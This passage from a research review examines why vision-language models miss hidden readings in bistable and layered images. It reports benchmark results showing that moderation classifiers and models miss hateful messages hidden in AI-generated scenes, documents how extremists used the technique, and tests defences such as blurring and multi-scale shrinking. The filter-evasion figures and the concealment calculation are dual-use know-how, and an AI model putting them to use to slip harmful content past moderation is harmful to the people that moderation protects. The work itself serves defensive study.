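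That may reflect captioning more than perception. "A line drawing of a woman" is an adequate caption, and steering towards "old" might change the model's estimate of her age without making the caption mention it. Steering the model and then asking "Is she young or old?" would separate these possibilities.

Agate concludes that the choice between readings happens after the vision encoder, because both pools were active whether the model favoured one reading or mentioned neither. The evidence suggests that the rabbit is present in the encoder's output when the model says "duck", but it is weaker on where the preference for the duck begins. Testing only whether each pool is active ignores how much stronger one is than the other, so the encoder could already be favouring the duck. The finding also covers only one model and one training run of the autoencoder. Agate mentions a related result from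 the AmbiBench collection, where Ma and colleagues raised the accuracy of InternVL3-2B from 29% to 42% by amplifying particular attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on the others.

### Competing patches

Takatsuki and colleagues traced the bird and rabbit readings through the language model, mostly in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first measured how much each layer added to the scores for "bird" and "rabbit" as the next word. Both scores rose sharply from about layer 20 of 32 and competed until the last layer. Between layers 20 and 26, much of the increase came from attention to image tokens. The heads that most favoured the bird attended to different parts of the drawing from those that most favoured the rabbit.

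Takatsuki and colleagues then used the logit lens, which converts a token's vector partway through the network into word probabilities, as if it were the final output. For the image tokens, it produced "bird" in some parts of the drawing and "rabbit" in others. Because the logit lens only reads vectors without changing them, they also replaced the vectors of one animal's patches with zeros. The probability of that animal's name fell almost to zero. The language model therefore receives evidence for each animal from separate patches of the same drawing, and its answer depends on that evidence.

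This explains why the changes to the picture described in the previous section worked. When Takatsuki and colleagues rotated the drawing or moved a red circle over it, they changed the number of bird patches relative to rabbit patches, and the model's preference broadly shifted with it.

Hints in the question worked differently. Takatsuki and colleagues had expected a hint such as "It starts with 'r'" to direct the model's attention to the rabbit's parts of the drawing. In an attention layer, each text token has a query vector, which the model compares with the vectors of the image tokens to decide where to attend. They ran the model with a useful hint but replaced only the query vectors with those from a run with a useless one ("It starts with 'x'"). If the hint worked by redirecting attention, the swap should have removed most of its effect, but it removed about 3%. The figures were similarly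 small for two other LLaVA models. They could not run the test on the remaining two models, whose attention layers have a different design.

Most of the hint's effect came through text processing. Information about the hinted letter moved from the hint to the last token of the prompt, mainly in layers 15 to 20, shortly before the scores for the two animals began to rise. So a hint mostly changes which word the model prefers, while the image evidence stays much the same.

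### One object, one name

The LLaVA models that counted one object in an ambiguous picture also tended to name one animal. To find out whether these behaviors are connected inside the network, Takatsuki and colleagues replaced the vector of one image token in the run on the ambiguous picture with the vector at the same position from a picture of a duck beside a rabbit. They repeated this for each token and measured how much the model's preference shifted from "1" to "2" when counting the objects, and from a full stop to "and" after naming the first animal.

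Most tokens had little effect, but a small number raised both measures together, which suggests that counting and listing depend on some of the same information. Most of the tokens that raised both measures were not the ones the logit lens had identified as bird or rabbit. The model can apparently have good evidence for both animals in some patches while information elsewhere indicates a single object to name.

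The pattern held across all five LLaVA models, except that in Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B some tokens made "and" much more likely while barely affecting the count. The count therefore can't be the only thing that limits the model to one name. The transplanted tokens also come from a picture with a real second animal, so they may carry information besides the number two.

### When the encoder registers mainly the scene

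There is decent evidence that both readings of the duck-rabbit reach the language model. For layered images, Qu and colleagues found something closer to the opposite.

To test moderation tools, one group of researchers made images that each combine one of 30 scene descriptions with a hidden message. They plotted CLIP's vectors for these images in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other. Images with the same scene clustered together whatever message they contained. The image vectors were also closer to CLIP's vector for the scene description than to its vector for the message.

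Qu and colleagues then mapped which parts of an image CLIP associated with particular words. For a picture of a damaged building, the maps for "truck" and "red bricks" highlighted the right places, but the maps for words describing the hidden symbol did not highlight it.

The message could still be present in the vectors even when a map of them clusters by scene. The method shows the largest differences, and a forest differs from a city street in far more ways than one hidden word differs from another. A linear probe is a more direct test, and Qu and colleagues trained one as part of their work on mitigation. They assembled about 3,000 layered images, half with hateful messages and half with harmless ones such as digits or a chair. A probe on the unchanged CLIP encoder classified 62% of the test images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When they retrained the encoder together with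 the probe, accuracy rose to 82%. Ordinary CLIP vectors therefore retain a faint trace of the message.

The probe had to learn a broad category covering 62 different messages, which may be harder than recognising a shape. A classifier on top of CLIP normally works from one summary vector for the whole picture, while a VLM receives a vector for each patch, and these could retain more information. Even so, the contrast with Agate's duck features is large, since many of them separated ducks from rabbits almost perfectly.

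Qu and colleagues trace the weakness partly to CLIP's training captions, which usually describe whatever is most obvious. A caption for the street scene would mention pedestrians and lights, so an encoder would gain little by also registering how the pedestrians' coats are arranged. The training images also date from before 2021, when pictures of this type were rare.

### Hidden characters and fine detail

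Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, tested how well newer models read hidden characters and looked for a cause in the images themselves. Their dataset, IlluChar, contains digits, English letters and Chinese characters in three sizes. Each image hides the characters in either a realistic generated scene or a noise texture such as stripes or dots. The researchers also showed the models the same characters in plain black on white. Ten people took the test for comparison. The table gives the percentage read correctly.

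| | Plain characters | Hidden in a scene | Hidden in noise | Small characters in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 5.2 | 25.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 4.9 | 28.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 3.8 | 16.7 | 48.7 |
| People | not tested | 99.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

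Hiding the characters lowered every model's score by at least 66 percentage points, and by up to 93 in the realistic scenes. The models are from 2025, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better. But the largest Qwen model barely outperformed one with a small fraction of its parameters, so size alone didn't help much.

The people behind the human scores had unlimited time, and all ten squinted or moved back from the screen without being prompted. When Tu and colleagues showed each image for only one second, accuracy fell to 60%. So the surface scene distracts people too, but they can overcome this by changing how they look at the image.

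To explain the models' failure, Tu and colleagues measured how much of each image consisted of coarse and fine detail. They broke the images down into spatial frequencies and added up the energy at each one:

E(r) = Σ |F(u, v)|²

F(u, v) is the strength of one frequency component, and the sum runs over all components at roughly distance r from zero frequency, where a larger r means finer detail. The images with hidden characters had far more energy at middle and high frequencies than the plain versions, but the characters were mostly in the low frequencies.

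Tu and colleagues then checked where a CLIP encoder directs its attention. Nearly all of the most-attended regions lay on the characters in the plain images, compared with 59.6% in the hidden versions. That share rose to 73.7% as they filtered out more of the fine detail and left the coarse detail alone. Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also read more characters as the fine detail disappeared. They call this high-frequency attention bias, meaning that fine texture draws the model's attention away from the larger shape.

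The filtering experiment is good evidence that fine detail causes the failure, but the attention part of the explanation is less certain. A plain image contains only the character, so almost any method would find the attention there. And 59.6% is still most of the attention, which is hard to reconcile with models reading about one hidden character in 25 in realistic scenes. Even when attention falls on the right patches, the encoder may register the wrong thing, such as a passer-by's coat that forms part of a stroke in a hidden letter.

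Size also matters, at least in noise, where Qwen3-VL-8B read 48.7% of the small characters but 0.6% of the large ones. Tu and colleagues' cost figures imply that the model uses about 960 tokens per image, so each token covers a square roughly 32 pixels wide. Their small characters are at most 150 pixels, or about five tokens, across. The large ones are at least 600 pixels, or about 19 tokens, across, and each token's square looks like noise on its own. In realistic scenes, however, the model read only 6.7% of the small characters.

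A preference for fine detail may belong to particular encoders and kinds of image rather than to vision-language models in general. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) cites earlier evidence that LLaVA-1.5 relies more on low frequencies in tests with corrupted images. It also reports that much of what researchers have called high frequency falls into the middle range when the scale is divided more finely. In *HAFI-VLM*, Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) compared three encoders and found that each had a characteristic balance of coarse and fine detail from layer to layer. This balance hardly varied between sets of images, and further training on questions about text in images barely changed it.

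### Images on the border

Hidden-face pictures, in which trees or other parts of a landscape also form a face, are useful for testing the distinction between encoding and reporting failures. Agate included them in the bistable set, although they resemble layered images because the landscape and the face are both present.

Both of Agate's pools, one for the face and one for the background, were active in 10 of the 15 pictures. Steering towards the face raised the number of captions that mentioned it from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. Steering towards the background did not raise the number that mentioned the background above the 5 in 10 that the model produced without steering. For some of these pictures, the face was in the encoder's output and steering brought it into the caption, as in a reporting failure. In the other five pictures, at least one pool was inactive even by Agate's lenient threshold.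 The type of picture therefore doesn't show which failure has occurred, so each image has to be checked on each model.

The small characters in IlluChar are also a borderline case. They are clearly layered images, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5V read about three quarters of them when the background is noise. Their encoders evidently capture a hidden shape when it is small enough and the background is meaningless.

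Encoding failures also vary in degree. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 6,000 layered images that hide harmless outlines or short words at three levels of prominence. Given the unaltered images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 1.1% of the faintest outlines, 5.5% of the middle group and 12.3% of the clearest. For words, the figures were 0.1%, 0.7% and 6.9%.

Liu and colleagues also found signs of a problem later in the model. They hid real words and scrambled versions of them, then used several methods to make the hidden pattern clearer before the model read it. With every method that returned a single answer, the model did 23 to 35 percentage points worse on the scrambled versions. Liu and colleagues point out that the different arrangement of the letters may explain part of this gap, but the gap is also consistent with the model using its knowledge of English to complete partly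 visible words. Such a model could still miss a hidden string that isn't a dictionary word, such as a slur with altered spelling, even after the encoder has registered most of the letters.

### What a different question can and cannot fix

In the usual design, the encoder processes the picture without any access to the question. Cui and colleagues write this as

Φ(I, Q₁) = Φ(I, Q₂) = Φ(I)

where Φ is the encoder, I is the image, and Q₁ and Q₂ are two different questions. "What is this?" and "Is there a word hidden in this?" produce identical visual tokens. The wording can change what the language model does with those tokens, including, according to *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, how much weight it gives to coarse and fine detail. It can't restore detail that the encoder left out.

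When a model represents a second reading but doesn't report it, a sensible first step is to change the question. Forced choices and hints both changed what the models reported about bistable images. Steering results on the young/old pictures suggest that a model given a neutral request can leave out a reading even when that reading's features are strong, so the question should name the distinction that matters.

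Rewording the prompt does almost nothing to fix an encoding failure. When Tu and colleagues told models to imagine squinting or viewing the picture from far away, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on characters hidden in scenes rose only from 3.8% to 3.9%. Blurring and shrinking the picture, which gives the encoder different input, helped far more. Qu and colleagues likewise found that neither warnings about hidden patterns nor step-by-step instructions made VLMs reliable on their images.

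Changing the view of an image can also help with a reporting failure. Turning the duck-rabbit changes the balance of duck and rabbit patches, which changes the answer. When the cause of a missed reading is unknown, a new view is therefore more likely to reveal that reading than another question about the same view.

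## Whether a second reading can carry harmful content past a filter

A model that overlooks the rabbit in a duck-rabbit drawing does no harm. The concern is an image whose overlooked reading would break a platform's rules if someone posted it openly. The claim that such an image can carry harmful content past a filter has three premises:

1. The harmful reading is available to the intended audience, so people looking at the image could find it.
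2. The filter acts on the harmless reading and allows the image.
3. People in the audience do reach the harmful reading.

The first and third premises are easy to confuse. Almost everyone could see a slogan that appears when they squint, but if nobody squints, nobody sees it. The third premise is about viewer share, the fraction of an image's actual audience that reaches the harmful reading.

If a filter would have allowed a slogan in plain black letters, hiding the slogan in a street scene did not help it get past the filter. A test of whether a second reading can carry harmful content past a filter therefore has to show the filter each message twice, once openly and once hidden.

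Hidden text in an image can also cause harm if an AI system reads it and follows it as an instruction. This is a separate security problem because no person needs to see the text.

### Documented use by extremists

In the autumn of 2023, users of the message board 4chan were mass-producing antisemitic memes with AI image generators. *For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023) describes how, within weeks of the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October, some of them moved from openly hateful pictures to ordinary scenes with hateful content embedded in them, such as Nazi symbols, slogans, an antisemitic caricature and portraits of Nazi leaders.

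The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism, found the technique on platforms other than 4chan. Its *Propaganda for Fun* has examples from Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok, including a snowy cabin scene that contains a Nazi symbol and a picture of people crossing water that contains a call for mass deportation. Some posters hinted at the hidden content. One posted a picture of migrants whose outlines form an antisemitic caricature, with a caption asking who was behind the migration.

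The technique has also been used offline. On 20 April 2024, Hitler's birthday, the Michigan chapter of a white supremacist group rented three roadside billboards near Detroit. One showed an apparently AI-generated mountain range with Hitler's image in it. The billboard company apologised and said the messages had been "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters".

These cases support the first premise. They also support the third for people who follow the threads where others share such images, since those people already know to look. The third premise remains open for everyone else. Cauberghs reports that the hidden messages often go unnoticed and work as a "once you see it" joke. Cauberghs also argues that subliminal messages can normalise extremist views, but gives no evidence that a message influences someone who never notices it.

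The evidence for the second premise is weaker. 4chan and Gab moderate lightly, so an image that stays up there may not have evaded anything. Neither Cauberghs nor ADL counts how many of these images platforms removed or how many people saw them. The billboard is the clearest case of content getting past a filter, but the company did not say whether its "filters" were software or staff. Its statement also covered all the messages, including some coded phrases.

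### The Hateful Illusion tests

Qu and colleagues tested the second premise directly. They collected 62 hateful messages (23 slurs or short phrases and 39 pictures of symbols) and used an image generator to blend each one into 30 scenes, such as a forest or a desert, producing 1,860 images.

Three members of the research team judged the images in two rounds. In the first, they looked at each original and reported whether they noticed a message straight away. In the second, they looked at blurred and shrunken copies of the remaining images. The majority decided each case. The three agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

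The annotators noticed the message at once in 1,031 images, which Qu and colleagues call "high visibility". In another 540, the "low visibility" group, they found it only in the altered copies. The team dropped the last 289, in which the annotators could not make out a complete message, and the remaining 1,571 images make up the Hateful Illusion dataset. The annotators spotted 81% of the successfully hidden symbols at first glance, but only 41% of the slurs and phrases.

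Qu and colleagues tested six moderation classifiers and nine VLMs on these images and on 62 others that showed the messages openly. Four of the classifiers are commercial, one from OpenAI, one from Google and two from Microsoft. The other two, Q16 and the safety checker that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion, are open-source. Researchers have used Q16 to find unsafe pictures in large training collections. For the VLMs, Qu and colleagues averaged the results of three yes-or-no questions about hateful or offensive content, two of which warned the model to look for hidden patterns.

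The table gives the percentage of images that each system flagged. It includes all six classifiers and four of the VLMs.

| System | Text, shown openly | Symbols, shown openly | Text, hidden | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft image moderation | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Microsoft multimodal moderation | 21.7 | 43.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
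| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2 | 23.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Q16 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 20.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9 | 82.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 59.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

GPT-4o flagged every openly shown message but only 2% to 3% of the hidden ones. Q16 caught the most hidden messages but still missed at least three quarters of them. None of the five VLMs left out of the table flagged more than 3.3% of either kind.

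Qu and colleagues also tried a longer question that led the models step by step through what people do to see such images. It lowered GPT-4o's rate to 0.4% and clearly helped only LLaVA-Next, whose rate on hidden text rose from under 1% to 10.2%. That improvement is hard to trust because, with the plain questions, LLaVA-Next had flagged only 2 of the 23 images (8.7%) that showed the text openly. A model that flags hidden slurs about as often as plainly written ones is probably responding to the wording of the question.

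In a separate test, the models had to name the hidden message. GPT-4o did best on the hateful images, naming 5.6% of the text and 6.5% of the symbols. On 260 images that each hid a single digit, Gemini 2 did best, at 9.5%. Since digits are harmless, a tendency to avoid repeating hateful content can't explain these failures. The results are more consistent with vision encoders that capture the scene but little of the shape hidden in it.

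### What the detection rates measure

These percentages measure only recall, so they don't show how often any of the systems would flag a harmless layered image or an ordinary photograph.

This matters most for Q16, which looks like the best filter in the table. It flagged 23% to 26% of the images whose message the annotators saw at once, and 19% of those whose message they saw only after blurring. If Q16 were detecting the messages, the gap between the two groups should be much larger. A simpler explanation is that Q16 flags some of the scenes themselves. For example, some of the images with hidden messages show damaged buildings, which a classifier might flag as disturbing whatever the message. If so, the message itself accounts for roughly 4 to 7 percentage points of Q16's rate. Testing the same scenes with a harmless digit in place of the hateful message would show whether Q16 is responding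 to the scene or the message.

GPT-4o's 100% score on openly shown messages is partly a result of how Qu and colleagues selected them. They asked GPT-4o whether each of 70 candidate messages was hateful and discarded the eight that it considered acceptable. This selection makes the comparison between open and hidden messages cleaner, though. GPT-4o had already recognised the remaining 62 messages as hateful, so hiding them is the most likely reason that it stopped flagging them.

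The commercial classifiers missed most of the messages even when they were shown openly. Converted from percentages, OpenAI's Omni caught 2 of the 62 open messages, Microsoft's image service 5, Google's SafeSearch 6 and Microsoft's multimodal service 22. All four also missed nearly all of the hidden messages, but only the multimodal service had caught enough open ones for its recall to fall much. Omni gives no separate verdict on hate, and Qu and colleagues counted any "unsafe" result as a success, which made the test lenient towards it.

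Harmful content can also get past VLMs when it is plainly visible. In *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) tested eight VLMs on about 1,500 images of 75 unsafe concepts, none of which depended on a hidden layer. Most of the models recognised what the images showed but sometimes classified it as safe. So a filter that allows a hateful layered image may have failed to detect the message, or may have detected it and classified it as safe.

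A rough calculation shows when hiding a message makes matters worse than posting it openly. The number of people who get the message is about

people reached = audience × (1 − recall) × viewer share

Suppose everyone who sees an openly posted message understands it, so its viewer share is 1. Hiding the message then spreads it further only if

viewer share > (1 − recall on open messages) / (1 − recall on hidden messages)

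For Omni on symbols, the right-hand side is 0.974 / 0.990, or 98%, so hiding a symbol would make a difference only if nearly every viewer noticed it. The threshold is about 57% for Microsoft's multimodal service and 20% for Q16. It is zero for GPT-4o, which would have blocked all of the open versions. Concealment is therefore a bigger problem for platforms whose filters work well on ordinary images.

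The calculation leaves out reports from human viewers. An open slur attracts reports that a hidden one may not, so the real thresholds are probably lower. The calculation also treats the 1,571 images as representative, although they come from only 62 messages and 30 scenes.

### Messages too faint to matter

One objection to the argument is that its second and third premises cannot both be true. If a message is faint enough to escape a model, the objection goes, it will also be too faint for the audience to notice, so the platform has nothing to worry about.

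GPT-4o and Gemini 2 both missed more than 90% of the messages in the 1,031 images where annotators noticed the message at once. If the objection were right, the models would have caught most of these and missed mainly the messages in the 540 faint images. GPT-4o caught 5.3% of the noticeable text and 4.0% of the noticeable symbols, and Gemini 2 caught 7.2% and 5.4%. Visibility did make a difference, since both models caught almost nothing in the faint group.

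However, unlike someone scrolling through a feed, the annotators were members of the research team who knew they were looking for hidden messages and had the list of possible messages. The objection may still hold for much of the hidden text, since even these annotators overlooked 59% of it at first.

In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested people who did not know what to expect. Their dataset, CamHarmTI, contains more than 4,500 posts, each combining an image with a short text. Each image contains a sentence whose missing word is camouflaged in the picture. In one example, people and picnic mats on a beach form a word that turns a post about a family outing into encouragement of suicide. The posts cover hate speech, threats, harassment, extremism and self-harm.

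The researchers camouflaged the words in three ways:

- **Object-formed text** spells the word with real objects, such as seashells on sand. Anyone looking at the shells can see the letters, so the word is in the open, although it isn't ordinary print.
- **Compositional text** forms the word from the arrangement of the whole scene, as in the "OBEY" picture. These are layered images in the usual sense.
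- **Luminance-modulated text** darkens parts of an ordinary picture slightly in the shape of letters.

In the first of two studies with people, 114 participants judged whether posts were harmful, without being told about hidden words. They judged 64% to 89% of the posts harmful, depending on the type of camouflage and on whether they used a phone or a computer. For compositional text, they judged 71% of the posts harmful on phones and 64% on computers.

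This is the best evidence that ordinary viewers reach the hidden reading, and it is fairly thin. The study used only six posts, two of each type, and all six were harmful. Without harmless posts for comparison, we can't tell how many people would have called any odd-looking post harmful. The posts also prompt viewers to search, since a sentence with a gap makes readers look for the missing word. The published percentages don't match whole numbers of judgements from the 97 phone users and 17 computer users, so some answers were probably missing.

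In the second study, four people who knew that the images contained words read 96% to 98% of them, based on 300 posts each. This strongly supports the first premise, because it shows that people could find the words. In a fast-moving feed, the rate may be closer to the 60% that Tu and colleagues measured when people had one second per image.

Together, these results answer the objection for many layered images, but they don't show what share of viewers would notice the hidden message in any image in circulation. Viewers who aren't expecting hidden messages seem to find many of them when something in the post cues them to look. Nobody has measured how many viewers find them without such a cue.

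### What the models read

Li and colleagues also tested 12 VLMs on CamHarmTI, with the same words in black on white as a control. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of words each model read correctly, then the percentage of compositional posts it judged harmful.

| Model | Plain text | Objects | Composition | Brightness | Composition: judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
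| Grok 4 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7 | 84.4 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.7 | 84.0 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.4 | 87.0 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 77.2 | 69.8 | 0.4 | 7.7 | 38.9 |

The models read most words that were made of seashells or fruit, so unusual lettering isn't the main difficulty. Their scores dropped sharply on compositional text, where the word emerges only from the arrangement of the scene. Of the 12 models, the small LLaVA-1.5-7B scored highest on this text, at 2.1%. The paper's abstract attributes that figure to ChatGPT-4o, but the full results list ChatGPT-4o at 0.3%.

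The last column shows why recall needs a second measurement. LLaVA-1.5-13B judged 39% of the compositional posts harmful but read 0.4% of the hidden words, and it never did both for the same post. Its verdicts must have rested on something else, such as the rest of the sentence or a general tendency to answer yes. Li and colleagues therefore also report how often a model both read the word and recognised the harm, which was at most 1% for every model on compositional text.

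The plain-text control also confirms that a model can read a harmful message and still fail to flag it. Gemini 2.5 Pro read almost all of the words when they were printed in black on white, yet it judged only 68% of those posts harmful. GPT-4o read every word and judged 73% harmful. Li and colleagues had already removed ambiguous cases from the test, so a platform using either model would have missed more than a quarter of the posts even when the text wasn't hidden.

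*Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from a broader benchmark, SmuggleBench. On 1,700 images whose harmful content people can read but models often can't, leading models, including GPT-5, had miss rates that reached more than 90%.

### Newer models

The Hateful Illusion tests used models from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are out of date. Later papers can make them look more current than they are. In 2026, for example, Chen and Soydaner repeated the figures for the six classifiers and nine VLMs as the baseline for their own method, without testing newer VLMs on the same images.

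Qu and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies concerned, which may have changed their services since. A company could also have trained a filter on layered images without announcing it. The published results cover particular products at particular times, so they can't show what a given platform would catch today.

The more recent tests measure whether models can read hidden content, not whether they flag it. In March 2026, Tu and colleagues published a test of hidden characters in which no model read more than about 5% of those in realistic scenes. That August, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ArmorOCR*, tested slightly newer models on AdvSpot, a benchmark of 383 pictures of hard-to-read text selected from tens of thousands of real-world images. They screened out harmful content, so the words are innocuous.

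One of the 13 categories in AdvSpot consists of text that an image generator has blended into a scene. GPT-5.1 and Kimi K3 each answered 5.7% of the questions about this text correctly, GLM-5.3 Flash 11.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 17.1%. These percentages imply a category of about 35 images, so the best and worst models differ by only four images. The test was also easier than moderation in one respect, because each question referred to a particular region of the picture and so indicated that there was text to find. A moderation filter usually has to detect the text without that hint.

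Low reading scores are good indirect evidence for the second premise, because a model that can't read a slogan can't apply a rule against it. They are less informative about symbols, which Tu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues did not test. Models could also improve quickly. Cao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to read this kind of text, and its accuracy on the same questions rose from 5.7% to 82.9%. The failure therefore comes from general-purpose training and may not last.

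General models up to the summer of 2026 were still likely to fail to read hidden text in a realistic scene. None of these tests covers the strongest systems of late 2026, so extending that conclusion to them would be a guess.

### Images with two rival readings

All of the tests so far use layered images or text that is hard to read for some other reason. No published test appears to use a truly bistable image with one harmful reading. Experiments on bistable images, such as those by Takatsuki and colleagues, use harmless subjects such as ducks and rabbits.

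The closest work, *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026), concerns photographs of things that could be either safe or dangerous. It defines an ambiguous image as one that has at least two plausible interpretations calling for different responses, one of them unsafe, with no visible detail to decide between them. Examples include a pile of unmarked capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs, two men in suits aiming rifles that could be film props, and a hobby drone carrying a module that could be a sensor or a timer. As of November 2026, Reddy, Yang and Zhai knew of no large dataset of this kind, so they generated their own for training.

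The two readings of the capsules exclude each other, as in the duck-rabbit, but the capsules look the same under both. A viewer who changes their mind about them only explains the picture differently. Looking longer can't settle which reading is correct, because that depends on a fact the picture doesn't show. In this respect the capsules are more like the disputed symbols than the duck-rabbit.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether small models would hold back when a user wanted advice about an ambiguous picture, such as how to store the capsules it showed. They did not test a filter. For the main test, they took images from an older safety benchmark and kept 931 questions on which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all agreed that the image was ambiguous. By one way of grading the replies, the unmodified Qwen 3.5 2B helped on 78% of these questions, and Gemma 4 E4B on 88%, as though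 the harmless reading were certain.

Those percentages depend heavily on the instructions given to the grader. Under a different set, the same Qwen model was counted as declining because of the ambiguity in 49% of cases rather than 22%. GPT-5.4 graded the replies and helped select the images, and Reddy and colleagues did not check either step against human judgement. The results still suggest that small models often act on a harmless reading of a picture when a dangerous one is also possible. They are weak evidence about evasion, because nobody in this experiment was trying to get anything past the model or to reach an audience with the pictures.

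What would happen with a bistable image has to be inferred. The first premise would easily hold, because both readings are in plain view. The second would depend on how the filter works. A model that first describes the image and then judges its own description would probably name one reading and ignore the other, as the LLaVA models did with ducks and rabbits. A filter that prompts the model directly about the harmful reading would have a better chance of catching it than with a layered image, because evidence for both animals reached the language model in the models that researchers have examined. As for the third premise, the two readings would compete equally for viewers' attention, and some people would see only the harmless one.

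Bistable images are also harder to make for a chosen message. A layered image can combine almost any word with almost any scene. Qu and colleagues paired 62 messages with 30 unrelated scenes, and their annotators could make out a message in 84.5% of the results. But the two shapes in a bistable image have to share the same lines. Even for ducks and rabbits, which suit each other unusually well, Takatsuki and colleagues kept only half of their 100 generated candidates. The two rates reflect different standards, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference in difficulty may explain why the hidden messages that Cauberghs and ADL describe are all in layered images.

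## Methods for recovering a hidden reading

When a vision encoder misses a hidden message, rewording the question rarely helps, so most defences change the picture before the encoder processes it. Others retrain the encoder or compare the picture with a library of known messages. Nearly all tests of these defences use layered images.

### Blurring and shrinking

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. In the "OBEY" street scene, a blur wider than a face but narrower than the strokes of the letters smears the faces and street lights into even patches but leaves the large dark areas that form the word. Shrinking a picture averages it in the same way and brings the parts of a letter closer together for the encoder. A character 600 pixels tall spans about 19 of Qwen3-VL-8B's visual tokens, but only about two when the picture is shrunk to a tenth of its height.

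Blurring tends to leave a picture in similar shades of grey, so many methods then increase the contrast. Histogram equalisation does this by spreading the pixels evenly over the range from black to white. Suppose the darkest quarter of a picture's pixels form a hidden letter that is only slightly darker than its surroundings. Equalisation spreads those pixels over the darkest quarter of the scale, so the letter's average brightness drops to about 12% while the background's rises to about 62%.

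Qu and colleagues tried three groups of transformations on their hateful layered images. The first hid detail by blurring the images, shrinking them or repeating them in a grid. The second changed colour or contrast, and the third picked out edges. The best combination, a blur followed by histogram equalisation, raised the share of images that GPT-4o flagged from 3% to 70% and the share that the open-source classifier Q16 flagged from 21% to 82%.

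These large gains are in recall only, because every image in the test was hateful. The Q16 figure also looks suspicious because Q16 had flagged only about 79% of the messages even when they were shown openly, weighted by the number of hidden images of each type. A filtered image is unlikely to show a message more clearly than a plain picture of it, so Q16 may also be reacting to the harsh, blotchy look the filter produces.

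Chen and Soydaner included harmless images in their test. They applied individual filters to images that hid either hateful messages or digits, then classified the filtered images with CLIP, without training anything. Balanced accuracy stayed near chance for most filters and reached about 60% at best. Some filters improved recall but also produced more false alarms. For instance, a filter with 82% recall and 60% balanced accuracy would have a specificity of only 38%. GPT-4o may handle filtered images better than a frozen CLIP encoder does, but Qu and colleagues' figures aren't enough to tell.

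### How much to shrink

An even simpler method is just to shrink the image. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested this on HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated images. Half hide words in Latin or other scripts, and half hide objects such as a cat or a cathedral. When asked directly what was in the full-size images, none of the eleven models found more than 5.4% of the words or the objects. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised every model's score to between 91% and 100% on both. The remaining errors came mostly from thin strokes in Chinese characters, which merged at small sizes, and from rare objects with indistinct outlines.

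Changing brightness or contrast without shrinking the image almost always failed. Li and colleagues tried this on a single picture that hides "New York", so the result is only suggestive, but it fits Qu and colleagues' findings. Extra contrast strengthens the distracting details along with the hidden shape unless a blur removes the details first.

The near-perfect scores need some caution because every image in HC-Bench contains something hidden, so the test can't detect a model that reports hidden content everywhere. When the first question fails, Li and colleagues' procedure also allows a second one that names the answer, such as whether "POLO" is in the image. At full size the models usually still answered no, so they were not simply agreeing. They might be more likely to agree when shown a tiny, unclear picture, and testing that would require thumbnails with nothing hidden in them.

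The right amount of shrinking also depends on the size of the hidden shape. Heavy shrinking brings out a letter that fills the picture but destroys a small word. Tu and colleagues therefore give the model several copies at once, in a method they call the Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception (SMSP). For each copy, they:

1. convert the picture to spatial frequencies and delete everything finer than a chosen limit, which imitates squinting;
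2. shrink the result and paste it in the middle of a white canvas of the original size, which imitates stepping back.

They use three copies and space their sizes evenly in ratio:

sᵢ = s₁ · (s₃ / s₁)^((i − 1)/2)

Here sᵢ is the scale of copy i. With s₁ = 0.1 and s₃ = 0.4, the middle copy has a scale of 0.2, so the copies of a picture 1,000 pixels wide are 100, 200 and 400 pixels wide. The limit on fine detail follows the same pattern. The model receives the three copies and the original together and gives one answer.

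The table shows the percentage of characters that each of five models read correctly in Tu and colleagues' test. For "Blur and contrast", the models saw the picture after Qu and colleagues' filter was applied, instead of the original.

| Model | Hidden in a scene, untreated | Hidden, blur and contrast | Hidden, SMSP | Plain, untreated | Plain, blur and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8 | 39.6 | 77.2 | 93.2 | 69.9 |
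| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.4 | 56.8 | 82.4 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
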